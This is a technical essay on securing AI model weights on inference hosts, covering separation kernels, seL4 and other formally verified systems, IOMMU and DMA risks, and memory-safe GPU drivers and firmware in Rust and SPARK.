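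*Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2008), the official report on the first evaluation, notes that the product technically satisfies no evaluation assurance level, because the profile mixed standard requirements with its own. The report comes from the NIAP, the government partnership that oversees such evaluations. People still usually give the result as EAL6+, on a scale that stops at 7, and the NIAP's *Common Criteria Certificate* (2011) for a later version also uses that label.

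The evaluation covered only one version of the kernel on one model of circuit card with one PowerPC processor. The kernel had no file system or user logins, and the tested configuration had no device drivers running with kernel privileges. Within those limits the evidence is strong, since the NSA's attackers failed and a proof supported the result. Kleidermacher told Schnakenburg that the kernel had essentially no defects, but no test or proof of a policy could establish that. Moving the kernel to different hardware required new approval. The proofs carried over, but evaluators had to examine the device drivers again. sec-certs' *Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel*, a database record, lists one such approval in July 2009, for an F-35 processor card.

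Other vendors sell separation kernels without that certificate. Lynx says LynxSecure is designed to satisfy the strictest military and aerospace requirements, which is a design claim, not an evaluation result. The German company SYSGO sells PikeOS, which combines a separation kernel with a hypervisor. Green Hills Software's *Security-Critical Overview* describes the company's system as the only one ever certified against the US profile. The MILS label alone tells a buyer little, because products had claimed to comply since the mid-2000s even though, according to EURO-MILS's *MILS Architecture*, no standard defined what a MILS kernel should contain. A later European project, certMILS, worked on a replacement profile in *MILS Community Feedback on the Separation Kernel Protection Profile Draft*.

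These kernels are very small by the standards of a GPU server. Debian counted more than 26 million lines in Linux. Rushby's *MILS Policy Architecture* gives 4,000 lines for a MILS separation kernel, 20,000 for the partitioning kernels used in avionics and 60,000 for a hypervisor. At an illustrative density of one usable flaw per 100,000 lines, the chance of having none would be 96 per cent for the separation kernel, 82 per cent for a partitioning kernel and 55 per cent for the hypervisor.

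### Why the NSA retired the profile

The NSA withdrew the profile three years after that first certificate, and sec-certs lists it as archived on 1 September 2011. The NSA's *NIAP and COTS Product Evaluations* reports difficulties with "assurance maintenance, scalability, cost and complexity" when the agency applied the profile to complex commodity platforms. Assurance maintenance means keeping a certificate valid as the product and its hardware change.

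McDermott, Montrose and colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory, in *Separation Virtual Machine Monitors*, agreed with the decision. They still thought separation kernels stronger than any alternative, but no longer considered it justifiable to build them on modern commodity hardware because of hardware "creep". Minnich (2022) describes an example in Intel servers, which contain a management engine that has more privilege than the operating system and can switch the machine on and rewrite its disks invisibly. The profile counted hardware and firmware as part of the product under evaluation, so every extra processor of this kind gave evaluators more to examine.

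The profile's introduction warned that conformance "by itself" did not give enough confidence that a larger system would protect national security information, because the designer of that system supplies the table of flows. If the table is wrong, even a flawless kernel will enforce it. The NSA's *IA Guidance Executive Summary*, from January 2009, described four ways of using such kernels in embedded systems and concluded that one of them needed a new architecture, since no reasonable guidance could make it safe. Galois' *Separation Kernel*, an account of a government-funded research project, calls the cost of writing applications for these kernels prohibitive.

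The NSA's stated problems were with evaluating kernels on complicated machines and keeping the results current. None of this shows that anyone broke a certified kernel. An AI server is far more complicated than the card on which INTEGRITY-178B passed its evaluation, because it has several GPUs that each run their own firmware, fast network cards and a management controller. seL4's published proofs go further than anything in the 2008 evaluation, so an operator could probably obtain a very good separation kernel. The operator would still lack a comparable evaluation of the hardware underneath it.

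### An AI host divided into partitions

A host that serves a finished model could use six partitions, with flows only where the arrows run:

```
network input --> scheduler --> GPU partition --> output guard --> network output
                                      ^
                                      |
        encrypted storage --> weight decryption
```

The network-input partition accepts requests and turns their text into token numbers, and the scheduler groups the requests into batches. The storage system, which holds only encrypted weights, stays outside the partitions. The decryption partition holds the key and passes plaintext weights to the GPU partition when the model loads. The GPU partition contains the model's code and the GPU driver. It sends new token numbers to the output guard, which checks their format and limits their rate before the network-output partition turns them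 back into text. Data cannot flow directly from the network to the decryption partition, or from the decryption or GPU partition to the network.

Under Levin and colleagues' method, flows towards the weights need no special trust, but the flow from the GPU partition back to the outside world does. The output guard must therefore be trustworthy, and it could be very short. The decryption partition also needs trust because it holds the key. In this diagram, the GPU partition resembles Rushby's red component, a large body of unverified code that holds a secret and whose output is checked before it leaves.

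This host would be harder to attack than an ordinary one. The chain of flaws in NVIDIA's Triton server let an outsider run code in the same program that held the model. Here, a flaw in the code that parses requests would give the attacker a partition with no weights in it. To go further, the attacker would need another flaw, either in the kernel itself or in the scheduler or GPU partition, where a list of token numbers would have to trigger it. The GPU partition would hardly shrink, because it would still contain NVIDIA's libraries and driver, and probably a copy of Linux, since NVIDIA wrote the driver for Linux. But an outsider could send it a narrower range of input.

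The decryption partition also needs protection from covert channels, which are ways to signal through something not meant to carry data, such as how long a program takes to respond. According to the NIAP's report, INTEGRITY-178B can eliminate most covert channels and slow the rest to any chosen rate, though this reduces performance. A rate limit can protect the weights without protecting the key. If 1,000 bits a second still leaked, stealing a two-terabyte model would take about 500 years, but stealing a 256-bit key would take a quarter of a second, and the thief could then use the key to decrypt any stored copy of the weights.

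### The GPU's direct access to memory

The British kernel of 1981 could ban direct memory access (DMA), but an AI host can't, because a GPU uses it to fetch commands and data from the host's memory. The processor's memory protection confines the programs in the GPU partition but does not apply to the GPU itself, so software that controls an unrestricted GPU can make it read the key from the decryption partition or overwrite the kernel. That software could then bypass every check in the diagram.

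The remedy is the IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of memory each device can reach. The separation kernel has to control its settings, since a GPU partition that could edit them could give itself access to everything. The NSA's profile let designers treat a DMA device as an active party with its own entries in the flow table. Network cards and storage controllers also use DMA, so they need entries too. But this approach requires trusting the IOMMU, its settings, the kernel code that programs it and any firmware that can change those settings. INTEGRITY-178B's evaluation provides little assurance here, because the tested card's security did not depend on other devices.

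Correct IOMMU settings protect the host's memory from the GPU, but they do not protect the plaintext weights, which sit in the GPU's own memory. Software that controls the GPU can copy the weights to any destination the settings allow. Even if the output guard were the only way out, a compromised GPU partition could disguise weights as answers. A server that produces 10,000 tokens a second, at two bytes per token, would take about three years to leak two terabytes. A thousand servers, each leaking a different part, would take little more than a day.

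A frontier model also tends to need more than one exit from its host. When the model is too large for one machine, GPUs on different machines have to exchange intermediate results, and the network cards may read GPU memory directly for speed. The settings must permit this, and software in the GPU partition controls what is sent, so weights could leave the host without passing through the guard. An operator can attach those cards to a closed network that connects only GPU hosts, but the network's switches then become part of the barrier, and an attacker who controls one host can attack the others over that network.

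For these reasons the GPU partition, unlike Rushby's red component, belongs to the trusted code base, along with the IOMMU settings. NVIDIA's kernel driver alone has more than a million lines, compared with about 4,000 for a separation kernel, so adding the kernel barely changes the total. To shrink the total, an operator would need a much smaller GPU driver or a GPU that keeps its memory secret from the driver.

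Most of the other partitions don't need to share the GPU host. According to the NSA's 2009 guidance, embedded-system developers wanted separation kernels to save size, weight and power, which are scarce in a fighter aircraft. These constraints matter much less to an operator who already runs thousands of GPU servers and could afford a few ordinary computers beside them. Such an operator can return to Rushby's original boxes and wires and put network input, scheduling and the output guard on separate machines, as RAND's partitioned inference data centre does for a whole site. A separation kernel on the GPU host would then only need to separate the decryption and GPU partitions.

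## Proving a small kernel correct: seL4 and its successors

Even a separation kernel with a single job can contain an exploitable flaw. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, points to critical vulnerabilities in QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, three commercial systems built on microkernels. These kernels were already small, because a microkernel contains only a few mechanisms and leaves drivers and services to run outside it as ordinary programs. Formal verification tries to remove the remaining flaws. Engineers specify exactly what the kernel should do, then prove mathematically that the code does it, and a computer checks every step of the proof.

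### What a proof excludes

An exploit for a kernel is a sequence of inputs that makes it do something it should never do, such as letting one program read another's memory. A proof that no sequence of inputs can have this effect rules out both the exploits a state has stockpiled and those nobody has found yet. The defender therefore doesn't need to know which exploits the attacker has, and the attacker can't find a new one by hiring more specialists or searching for longer.

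Finding and fixing flaws cannot give the assurance that a proof does. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 2026) describes an automated run that found 948 flaws in Linux that could let an ordinary program gain extra privileges, but nobody knows how many are left.

The best-known verified kernel is seL4, a microkernel from the Australian research group Trustworthy Systems. Klein (2009) presented it as the first complete, general-purpose operating-system kernel with a formal proof of functional correctness, meaning the code always follows its specification. According to the seL4 project, nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since the team finished that proof in 2009.

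The simple model of flaw density gives an estimate of how much the proof helps. In 2009 seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code, and the proof left out the assembly code and about 1,200 lines of C that start the kernel. Verification therefore cuts the code that could contain a flaw from 9,300 lines to about 1,800. At one usable flaw per 100,000 lines, this raises the chance of having none from 91 to 98 per cent, which may not justify the effort. If the true density is ten times higher, the chance rises from 39 to 84 per cent, so proof is most valuable when the density estimate is unreliable.

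### How seL4 limits what a program can reach

seL4 controls access with capabilities. A capability is a token that names one object, such as a page of memory or a communication channel, and lists what its holder may do with that object. The kernel keeps the tokens where programs cannot alter them, and a program must present the right one with each request. Linux mostly decides by asking which user is running the program, so any program that a user starts can normally open all of that user's files.

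According to Heiser, seL4 keeps a small, fixed amount of memory for itself when it starts and gives one initial program the capabilities for all the rest. That program converts blocks of free memory into objects such as threads, page tables and channels, then passes capabilities for them to other programs, optionally with fewer rights. It can later revoke a capability, which also cancels every copy derived from it. Because the kernel never allocates memory on its own, no program can make the kernel run out of memory.

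On a partitioned AI host, the initial program could give the decryption partition the only capability for the page that holds the key. The GPU partition would receive a capability for the channel that delivers plaintext weights, but none for the decryption partition's other resources. Code that took over the GPU partition could still make any request, but it would have no capability for the key's page.

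Capabilities can also prevent "confused deputy" attacks, in which a program without access to a file tricks a more privileged service into accessing the file for it. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw of July 2025 was of this general kind, since a root process acted on settings supplied by the container it was setting up. A service on seL4 can act on an object using a capability that the caller supplies, so the caller gains no access it didn't already have. This protection works only if the designer doesn't give the service broad capabilities of its own.

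### The chain of proofs

The chain starts with an abstract specification, which describes in formal logic what each request does to the kernel's state. The team then proved that the C code refines this specification. This means that whenever a state a of the specification matches a state c of the C program, written R(a, c), and the C code can move from c to c′, the specification can move from a to some a′ such that R(a′, c′) holds. The kernel starts in a matching state, so by induction it is still in one after any number of steps. The specification contains no crashes or buffer overflows, so the C code cannot have any either.

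The proof covers the kernel's C code, but the computer runs machine code produced by GCC, a compiler with hundreds of thousands of lines. The team built a separate tool to prove that each compiled kernel's machine code means the same as the C code in the proof, so they did not have to prove GCC correct. A compiler bug that changed the kernel's behaviour would make this check fail.

A kernel can also correctly implement a bad specification. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* therefore describes further proofs that the specification enforces integrity and confidentiality. Integrity means that a program can change only what its capabilities allow. Confidentiality means that a program cannot learn anything it has no authority to learn. The precise definition of confidentiality compares two runs of the machine. If two states look the same to an observer before a step, they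 must still look the same afterwards, however much the secrets in them differ. Rushby's equations for separation kernels express much the same two properties.

Integrity carries over from the specification to the C code fairly easily, because code that does only what the specification permits cannot make a forbidden change. Confidentiality is harder. If the specification allows the kernel to return either 0 or 1, code that returns the value of a secret bit follows the specification but leaks the secret. The team had to remove such open choices before the proof about the specification could apply to the code.

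### What the proofs cost

Trustworthy Systems reports that the original proof ran to 200,000 lines, or about 3,500 printed pages, for 7,500 lines of C. Design, documentation, coding and verification together took about 25 person-years, including research into new methods and tools. Heiser attributes 11 person-years to the functional-correctness proof, excluding the reusable tools, and gives the verified code as 8,500 lines. By either count of the code, each line of C needed roughly 25 lines of proof.

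seL4 now has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, and its proofs have grown to well over a million. Much of that growth comes from new properties and new processors. Heiser thinks the original effort was no greater than that of conventional high-assurance engineering, which ends without a proof, and INTEGRITY-178B's three-year evaluation makes this plausible.

Heiser cites research that found verification effort rising with the square of the specification's size. NVIDIA's kernel driver has about 135 times as many lines as the C code that Heiser counts. If its specification were also 135 times as long, verifying it with the same methods would take some 200,000 person-years. Even if effort grew only in proportion to size, it would take about 1,500. Verifying a driver of this size was impractical with the methods of 2009, though splitting it into modules would help, and AI-written proofs may too.

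### Which machines the proofs cover

Each proof applies to particular source code, built with particular settings for a particular processor. seL4's *Verified Configurations* lists which proofs hold for which configurations, but parts of it are out of date. In June 2026, Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the verification work, proved functional correctness on RISC-V for MCS, a version of seL4 that can strictly limit how much processor time each program uses. In August it completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm. The binary column below follows Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*.

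| Processor and version | C code follows specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Machine code matches C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm, including support for virtual machines | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V, MCS version | Yes, since June 2026 | No | No |
| 64-bit x86 (Intel and AMD) | Yes, without the optimised message path | No | No |

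Many GPU servers use x86 processors, for which seL4's proofs cover the least. The verified x86 version also leaves out support for virtual machines, which an operator would want for running NVIDIA's driver inside Linux. The proofs cover much more on 64-bit Arm, and NVIDIA sells GPU servers with Arm processors, but the verified Arm version targets the Jetson TX2, a small development board.

No verified version of seL4 uses more than one processor core. An unverified version runs on several cores, with a lock that lets only one of them into the kernel at a time. In an abstract for the seL4 summit (2026), Zhu reports that this design can add around 50 per cent to the time critical operations take. Zhu's group at UNSW Sydney prefers a "multikernel", which runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core, so that each copy behaves much like the single-core kernel in the existing proofs. Heiser says its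 verification is in progress. Until it is finished, the operator of a GPU server, which has dozens of cores or more, can run a verified kernel only by leaving nearly all of them idle.

### What the proofs assume

A proof about code depends on assumptions about everything outside that code, and attackers can look for flaws there. seL4's developers have published several examples, including two flaws described in the July 2026 release notes that affected verified versions. One let a program with enough capabilities crash the kernel by requesting a processor cache operation on a page of memory that was no longer in use. The proof had assumed that such operations work. The other let the contents of one register pass between programs when the kernel switched from one to another. Assembly code handles that switch, and the proof also assumes that code is correct.

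Unverified versions did worse. The same release fixed a flaw in the x86 support for virtual machines that let a malicious guest, working with the program that manages it, run code inside the kernel. The seL4 project (2025) had fixed a kernel crash in the same x86 support the previous November, and the seL4 project (2024) had fixed one on multicore Arm machines running virtual machines. A GPU host would use these features. A later release, 17.0.0, followed an audit of code outside the proofs, and the developers thank Anthropic for reporting several of the issues.

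The boot code is another gap. It detects the machine's memory and devices and creates the first capabilities, so an error there could give a program access it shouldn't have, which the rest of the kernel would allow. At the summit, Schwyn of Neutrality, a company building a cloud platform on seL4, proposed moving these decisions out of the kernel into a separate program that runs first. This would give the verified code a clearer starting point, though someone would still have to check the new program.

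The most serious gap for a machine with a GPU is direct memory access. None of the verified versions accounts for the IOMMU, so the proofs cover what programs do through the processor and assume that no device undermines them. Heiser's group reported in 2026 that it was working on a clean model of the IOMMU, an early step towards a proof.

The proofs also assume that the processor behaves as described in its manual. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows, and no proof about software prevents that. For Arm and RISC-V, seL4's proofs now connect to formal descriptions of the instruction set, which reduces the risk that the team misread the manual but doesn't show that a given chip matches the description.

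The confidentiality proof doesn't model how long operations take, so it doesn't rule out a program learning a secret by measuring how quickly its own memory responds after another program has used the cache. UNSW developed a defence called time protection. The kernel clears the processor's caches and other short-term state whenever it switches partitions, divides any cache that the partitions share, and makes every switch take the same length of time.

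Closing timing channels requires hardware support that is often missing. Sison (2026) reports that tests on x86 and two Arm platforms found short-term state that software could not clear, so some timing channels were impossible to close. Making switches take a fixed time worked measurably well. The group has since built time protection on an open RISC-V processor design and proved parts of it down to the C code, but the full proof is unfinished. As with other covert channels, the main danger is to the short decryption key rather than the weights.

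### Where other verified systems failed

The same pattern appears in software unrelated to seL4. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested three programs with machine-checked proofs, each designed to keep data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or make them return wrong answers to clients.

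None of the 16 bugs was in the protocol code that the proofs covered. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connected the proved part to the network and the disk, such as the code that decoded incoming messages. Three were in the specifications, which omitted something a user would expect. Two were in the verification tools, where a mistake can let an unproved program pass as proved.

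Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) had reported a similar result in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. They compiled randomly generated programs with several compilers and looked for disagreements, which exposed more than 325 bugs. They spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert, a compiler that is partly proved correct. The few errors they found were outside the proved part, and after the developers fixed them, the tests could no longer make CompCert produce wrong code, though they had done so with every other compiler tested.

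The proved code in these studies held up remarkably well, so they are not evidence that proof doesn't work. But an attacker could learn from them to look for bugs at the boundary between proved and unproved code. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing tool aimed only at that boundary, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. Defenders can use such tools too, and a boundary of a few hundred lines is much easier to test thoroughly than a whole kernel.

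### The helicopter test

The best-known attack on a system built around seL4 was part of High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. One of its test vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. When the programme began, a red team of professional hackers could easily take over the aircraft.

The engineers kept some of the existing software, using a method that *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) calls a "cyber-retrofit". Engineers first put the existing software, including Linux, into a virtual machine on top of seL4. They then split it into several virtual machines with limited channels between them, and finally move the most critical functions out of Linux into small programs that run directly on seL4. On the helicopter, less critical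 software such as the camera software could stay in Linux because seL4 isolated it from the flight-control functions.

The red team attacked again in 2015. *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (Hartnett, 2016) reports that the team had six weeks with the helicopter and started inside one part of its computer system, with more access than a real attacker could expect. The team failed to break out of that part or disrupt the helicopter's operation. In 2021, DARPA invited visitors to the DEF CON hacking conference to try to take over a drone protected by seL4, and Heiser says nobody succeeded.

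The test was demanding because the attackers started inside the machine, as if they already had the exploits needed to get there. But six weeks of work by one team is well short of what RAND expects from a top-priority state operation, and Anderson distrusted failed break-ins as evidence of security. The proof is stronger evidence for the kernel. The test adds evidence that the engineers connected the parts sensibly, which no proof about seL4 alone could establish.

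The helicopter was also an easier case than an AI server in one important respect. Its designers could accept losing the camera's software because the flight controls did not depend on it, whereas losing the software that drives an AI server's GPUs would be unacceptable.

### Isolation in the cloud and on phones

seL4's successors mostly isolate virtual machines, which lets customers keep their existing software. In 2021 Columbia Engineering announced SeKVM, a version of Linux's KVM hypervisor with a proof that it protects its virtual machines on multiprocessor hardware. Its designers did not verify all of KVM. They moved the few functions that isolation depends on into a small core and took away the remaining code's access to the virtual machines.

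Amazon Web Services (AWS) has brought a similar design into commercial use. Its Nitro hypervisor used to enforce isolation as well as handle drivers and business rules. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* describes how AWS moved the enforcement into a new component, the Nitro Isolation Engine. The old hypervisor still controls which virtual machines to create and when to run them, but it must send the engine any request that touches their memory or processor state, and the engine checks each request before carrying it out. An attacker who took over the old hypervisor could shut down customers' virtual machines but, if the proof and its assumptions hold, could not read their data.

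AWS designed the engine for verification from the start and wrote it in a subset of the programming language Rust. Each function has a contract specifying what must be true before and after it runs. For example, a virtual processor that sends a request to switch itself on must already be on, so the function must return an "already on" error and change nothing else. The proof shows that the function always finishes and meets its contract. It also covers integrity, and it covers confidentiality in the same two-run sense as seL4's proof.

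*Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) reported 260,000 lines of models and proofs in December 2025, and Amazon Science later reported 330,000. The engine runs on AWS's 192-core Graviton5 chips, so it has gone further than seL4 on multicore hardware, which matters to data centres. AWS used two more tools to verify the locks that coordinate those cores.

The proofs still cover only part of the engine. Saidi says in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that they cover the requests that create, run and remove a virtual machine, and that they assume a correct Rust compiler and correct hardware. Chong, Dockins and colleagues list managing PCI devices among the functions still to be verified. GPUs are PCI devices, so the missing part is the one an AI server would need most. Outsiders also cannot yet check the proofs, though AWS plans to let third parties inspect them and the source code.

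Google's pKVM hypervisor protects virtual machines on Android phones. Like the Nitro engine, it runs beneath a large untrusted system, in this case Android's Linux kernel, and stops that kernel from reading a protected virtual machine's memory. Many of the phone attacks that Google has analysed ended with control of the kernel, which would not be enough to read a protected virtual machine.

pKVM's assurance comes from a certificate. Google's *Android’s pKVM Becomes First Globally Certified Software to Achieve Prestigious SESIP Level* (2025) announced that it had reached Level 5, the highest in a scheme for evaluating connected devices. SecurityWeek's *Google Says Android pKVM Earns Highest Level of Security Assurance* explains that this level means resistance to highly skilled, motivated and well-funded attackers. The testing company DEKRA carried out the evaluation, which, according to DEKRA's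 *Strengthening Digital Trust for IoT Devices* (2025), was the first at this level for software designed for large-scale consumer devices. The result is good evidence that experts tried hard and failed. Unlike a proof, it can't exclude a flaw that they missed and a state has found.

### Cheaper proofs in Rust

Some newer kernels are designed to be easier to prove correct. The Verus tool lets programmers write specifications next to their Rust code and passes most of the reasoning to an automatic solver. Rust helps because its compiler already tracks which part of a program may change which data. Establishing this takes much of the effort in verifying C code.

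*Atmosphere* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a microkernel built using Verus. It reports a little over three lines of proof for each line of code, compared with roughly 25 for seL4. *VeriSMo* (Zhou and colleagues, 2024) applies Verus to a security module that runs inside a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor shields from the hypervisor. An operator would need something close to this for a program that holds a decryption key.

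The comparison with seL4 makes the newer tools look somewhat better than they are. Atmosphere has no counterpart to the proof that seL4's machine code matches its source, so its users have to trust the Rust compiler. They also have to trust Verus and its solver, which are much larger than the core of Isabelle/HOL, the program that checks the proofs of seL4 and the Nitro engine. This extra trust is a real drawback, given the tool bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found. Even so, an eightfold reduction in proof makes it reasonable to verify small components that nobody would have spent 11 person-years on.

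### An unverified driver on a verified kernel

The central objection to using any of this work to protect model weights is that even a fully correct kernel would still host a flawed GPU driver with access to the plaintext. An attacker who took over the driver could use it to read the weights, and seL4 would correctly allow this because the driver has permission to read them.

Supporters of seL4 reply that the driver can be confined. LionsOS, an operating system that Heiser's group has built on seL4, can run an unmodified Linux driver in its own virtual machine and use the IOMMU to limit which memory the device reaches. Heiser says the driver then cannot compromise the rest of the system. But no current seL4 proof covers the IOMMU, so this part of the reply depends on ordinary engineering, not proof. Heiser also advises against reusing Linux drivers for safety-critical devices because each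 one brings in so much code, and the GPU is the critical device on an AI server.

Verifying the driver instead would require a formal model of the device it controls, as well as a large budget. At the 2026 summit, Podhradsky of Galois described verifying an existing Ethernet driver, for which the team had to reconstruct such a model from the chip's data sheet. Murphy of UNSW warned that data sheets are often wrong or incomplete. A GPU is far more complicated than an Ethernet chip, and much of its behaviour depends on NVIDIA's closed firmware.

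Confinement still protects everything the driver does not need to access, especially the decryption key, and it limits where stolen weights can go. A server with a 400-gigabit network card could send out a two-terabyte model in 40 seconds, but a single server behind a rate-limited output guard would need about three years.

The guard may therefore be a better place for a verified kernel than the GPU host. On a separate machine, it needs no GPU, no Linux and only one core, since the rate limit keeps its traffic to about 20 kilobytes a second. It could run on a small Arm board of the kind that seL4's proofs already cover. Its largest unverified parts might be its network drivers, which can be small. LionsOS has an Ethernet driver of 569 lines, while the Linux driver for the same hardware has 4,775. The Institute for Defense Analyses has already built a comparable device with seL4, in which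 only one small program can access both a sensitive network and an open one.

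## Rewriting kernels, drivers and firmware in memory-safe languages

NVIDIA could rule out one large class of flaws in its kernel driver by writing it in a memory-safe language, which guarantees that a program cannot read or write memory not allocated to it. This would take much less work than proving the driver correct, which is impractical with the methods used for seL4. Linux, NVIDIA's kernel driver and the core of PyTorch are mostly in C or C++, which do not give this guarantee. Python and Java do, but they need a large support program to manage memory, so they suit kernels poorly. Rust gives the guarantee without that program, so most projects that rewrite kernels and drivers use it.

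### Two memory flaws, and how Rust stops them

A use-after-free happens when a program keeps using memory it has already freed. Suppose two parts of a driver hold the address of the same block of memory. One part frees the block, and the kernel reuses it to store the address of a function that it will call later. If the other part then writes to the block, an attacker who controls what it writes can choose which code the kernel runs instead. The flaw that Quarkslab found in NVIDIA's open kernel driver was a use-after-free.

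An out-of-bounds write goes past the end of a block of memory. If a program sets aside 64 bytes for a name and copies in an 80-byte one without checking its length, the last 16 bytes overwrite whatever comes next, such as a record of whether the user is an administrator. Of the two phone GPU flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, Charrier and colleagues describe the Adreno flaw as a use-after-free and the Mali flaw as an out-of-bounds write.

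In Rust, every piece of memory has exactly one owner, and the program frees the memory when the owner goes out of use. Other code can borrow a reference to it, but the compiler rejects any program in which a reference might outlive the memory. It also rejects programs that change data through one reference while another is still reading it. The compiler refuses this program, for example:

```
let job = vec![1, 2, 3];    // job owns the memory
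let view = &job;            // view borrows it
drop(job);                  // error: view still needs it
println!("{:?}", view);
```

A C compiler would accept the equivalent.

The Rust compiler can catch an out-of-bounds write at compile time only when it knows the sizes involved. Usually the length arrives with the data, so the compiler adds a check that runs each time and stops the program if the write would go past the end of the buffer. An attacker may then be able to crash a server, which disrupts service but doesn't expose the weights.

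### The evidence from Android

Google has the best evidence that adopting memory-safe languages works on a large scale. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 memory-safety flaws made up less than 20 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time. The count covers code from Google and from outside projects, in C, C++, Java, Kotlin and Rust. The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 by 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the smaller share is not simply the result of other flaws becoming more common.

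Google achieved this mainly by writing new code in Rust, and left most of the old C++ in place. In the first three quarters of 2025, Google's developers added slightly more Rust than C++ to Android, after subtracting deletions.

Vander Stoep also reports that Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and had fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical figure of about 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++.

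One flaw is too few to estimate a rate precisely, but chance alone can't explain a gap this wide. If flaws turn up at random, a count of one is consistent with a true average of up to about 5.6, or 1.1 per million lines, which is still some 900 times lower than the C and C++ figure. It is less clear that the two kinds of code are comparable. Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022) gave the higher density for "many" C and C++ components, with media code as an example, and media code has to process untrusted files. The Rust code is also newer, so researchers have had less time to search it. These differences probably inflate the ratio, but they seem unlikely to account for most of it.

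If NVIDIA's kernel driver had the Rust density of memory-safety flaws, its 1.17 million lines would contain 0.23 flaws on average, with a 79 per cent chance of containing none. At the C and C++ density, they would contain more than 1,100, though attackers could not reach or exploit all of them.

The switch doesn't seem to have slowed Google down. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size made by overlapping groups of developers. Rust changes spent about 25 per cent less time in review, and developers had to withdraw medium and large ones about a quarter as often.

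### Rust in Linux and Windows, and drivers for GPUs

Linux now accepts drivers written in Rust, though almost all of the kernel is still in C. Android's version of Linux 6.12 included Google's first production Rust driver. Microsoft has shipped some Rust in the Windows kernel since 2023, beginning with part of its graphics code, but this does little to protect model weights because few AI servers run Windows.

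The most relevant Linux project is Nova, a Rust driver for NVIDIA GPUs. Rust for Linux's *Nova GPU Driver* presents it as the successor to Nouveau, an open driver that dates from about 2009 and was built by reverse engineering NVIDIA's hardware. AI servers generally run NVIDIA's own driver instead of Nouveau, and the CUDA libraries rely on it, so replacing Nouveau doesn't by itself remove any C from the servers' trusted code base.

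Nova could still become useful to an operator because its developers have split it into separate parts. One part, nova-core, starts the GSP (the GPU's control processor) and sends it commands through a queue, and another, nova-drm, provides the usual graphics functions. A separate driver can also run on top of nova-core and split the GPU between virtual machines. Nova-drm then runs inside the virtual machines, which leaves relatively little code on the host, where a flaw would do the most damage.

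Nova is unfinished. Open Source For You's *NVIDIA Nova Driver Gains Linux 7.3 Support* describes work on starting the GSP, virtual GPUs, and the Hopper and Blackwell chips common in data centres. *NVIDIA sube su vGPU a Nova* (Maldonado, 2026) reports that part of the virtual-GPU code will go into Linux 7.5 and the rest will not arrive before 7.6. *Nova* (Krummrich and Hubbard, 2026), the outline of a conference talk for October, describes the driver and the Rust interfaces it needs to the rest of Linux as still in development.

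Even a finished Nova would leave closed software above and below it. Its developers can keep it simple largely because the GSP firmware now does the complicated work. The Linux kernel documentation page *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* explains that Nova passes a signed firmware image to a security processor on the GPU, which checks the signature and starts the firmware. Nova therefore relies on firmware that its developers can't read. CUDA's libraries and user-mode driver would also remain. The agenda for the Linux Plumbers Conference's *Nova GPU Workshop* lists the firmware and CUDA separately from the driver.

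A newer project, nvdriver, does aim to replace the kernel driver that AI servers use. Linuxiac's *Unofficial NVIDIA Linux Kernel Driver Emerges with CUDA Support* (2026) reports that nvdriver's developers reverse-engineered NVIDIA's driver with the help of AI and wrote the replacement mostly in Rust. Existing CUDA libraries and PyTorch run on it unchanged. It is experimental, and its developers have tested it most on the V100, an old data-centre GPU.

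An operator guarding weights would not want to use nvdriver as it stands. It is designed to remove restrictions in NVIDIA's software, and it lets other devices access GPU memory directly, which an attacker could use to extract weights. But it is evidence that an outside project can now build a working substitute for NVIDIA's driver, and a security-minded team could build one with fewer features.

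Tyr, a Rust kernel driver for Arm's Mali GPUs, is a similar project for phones. Ježek mentions updates to it in *Ovladač Nvidia Nova s novinkami pro jádro Linux 7.3*. Tyr would not have stopped the Mali attack of 2025, because that flaw was in the user-mode library, which Tyr does not replace. Likewise, running Nova on a server would not stop an attack that exploited a flaw in NVIDIA's user-mode driver.

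### SPARK in NVIDIA's firmware

NVIDIA has written some of its closed firmware in SPARK, a subset of Ada that is stricter than Rust. SPARK's tools try to prove that a program can never have a run-time error such as a buffer overflow. Where Rust would check an index each time the program runs, SPARK's tools prove beforehand that the index is always in range. Programmers can also add contracts, like those in AWS's Nitro engine, and prove that the code meets them.

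*NVIDIA*, a case study by AdaCore, which sells the SPARK tools, traces NVIDIA's adoption of SPARK to a question from its security team: "What if we just stopped using C?" In a three-month trial in late 2018, a small team converted nearly all of two programs from C to SPARK. One was the root of trust for several other security processors, the code whose correctness they relied on. NVIDIA now uses SPARK for the code that checks whether GPU firmware is genuine, for boot code and for parts of an isolation kernel. An engineer who compared SPARK modules with their C equivalents found almost identical machine code and no loss of speed.

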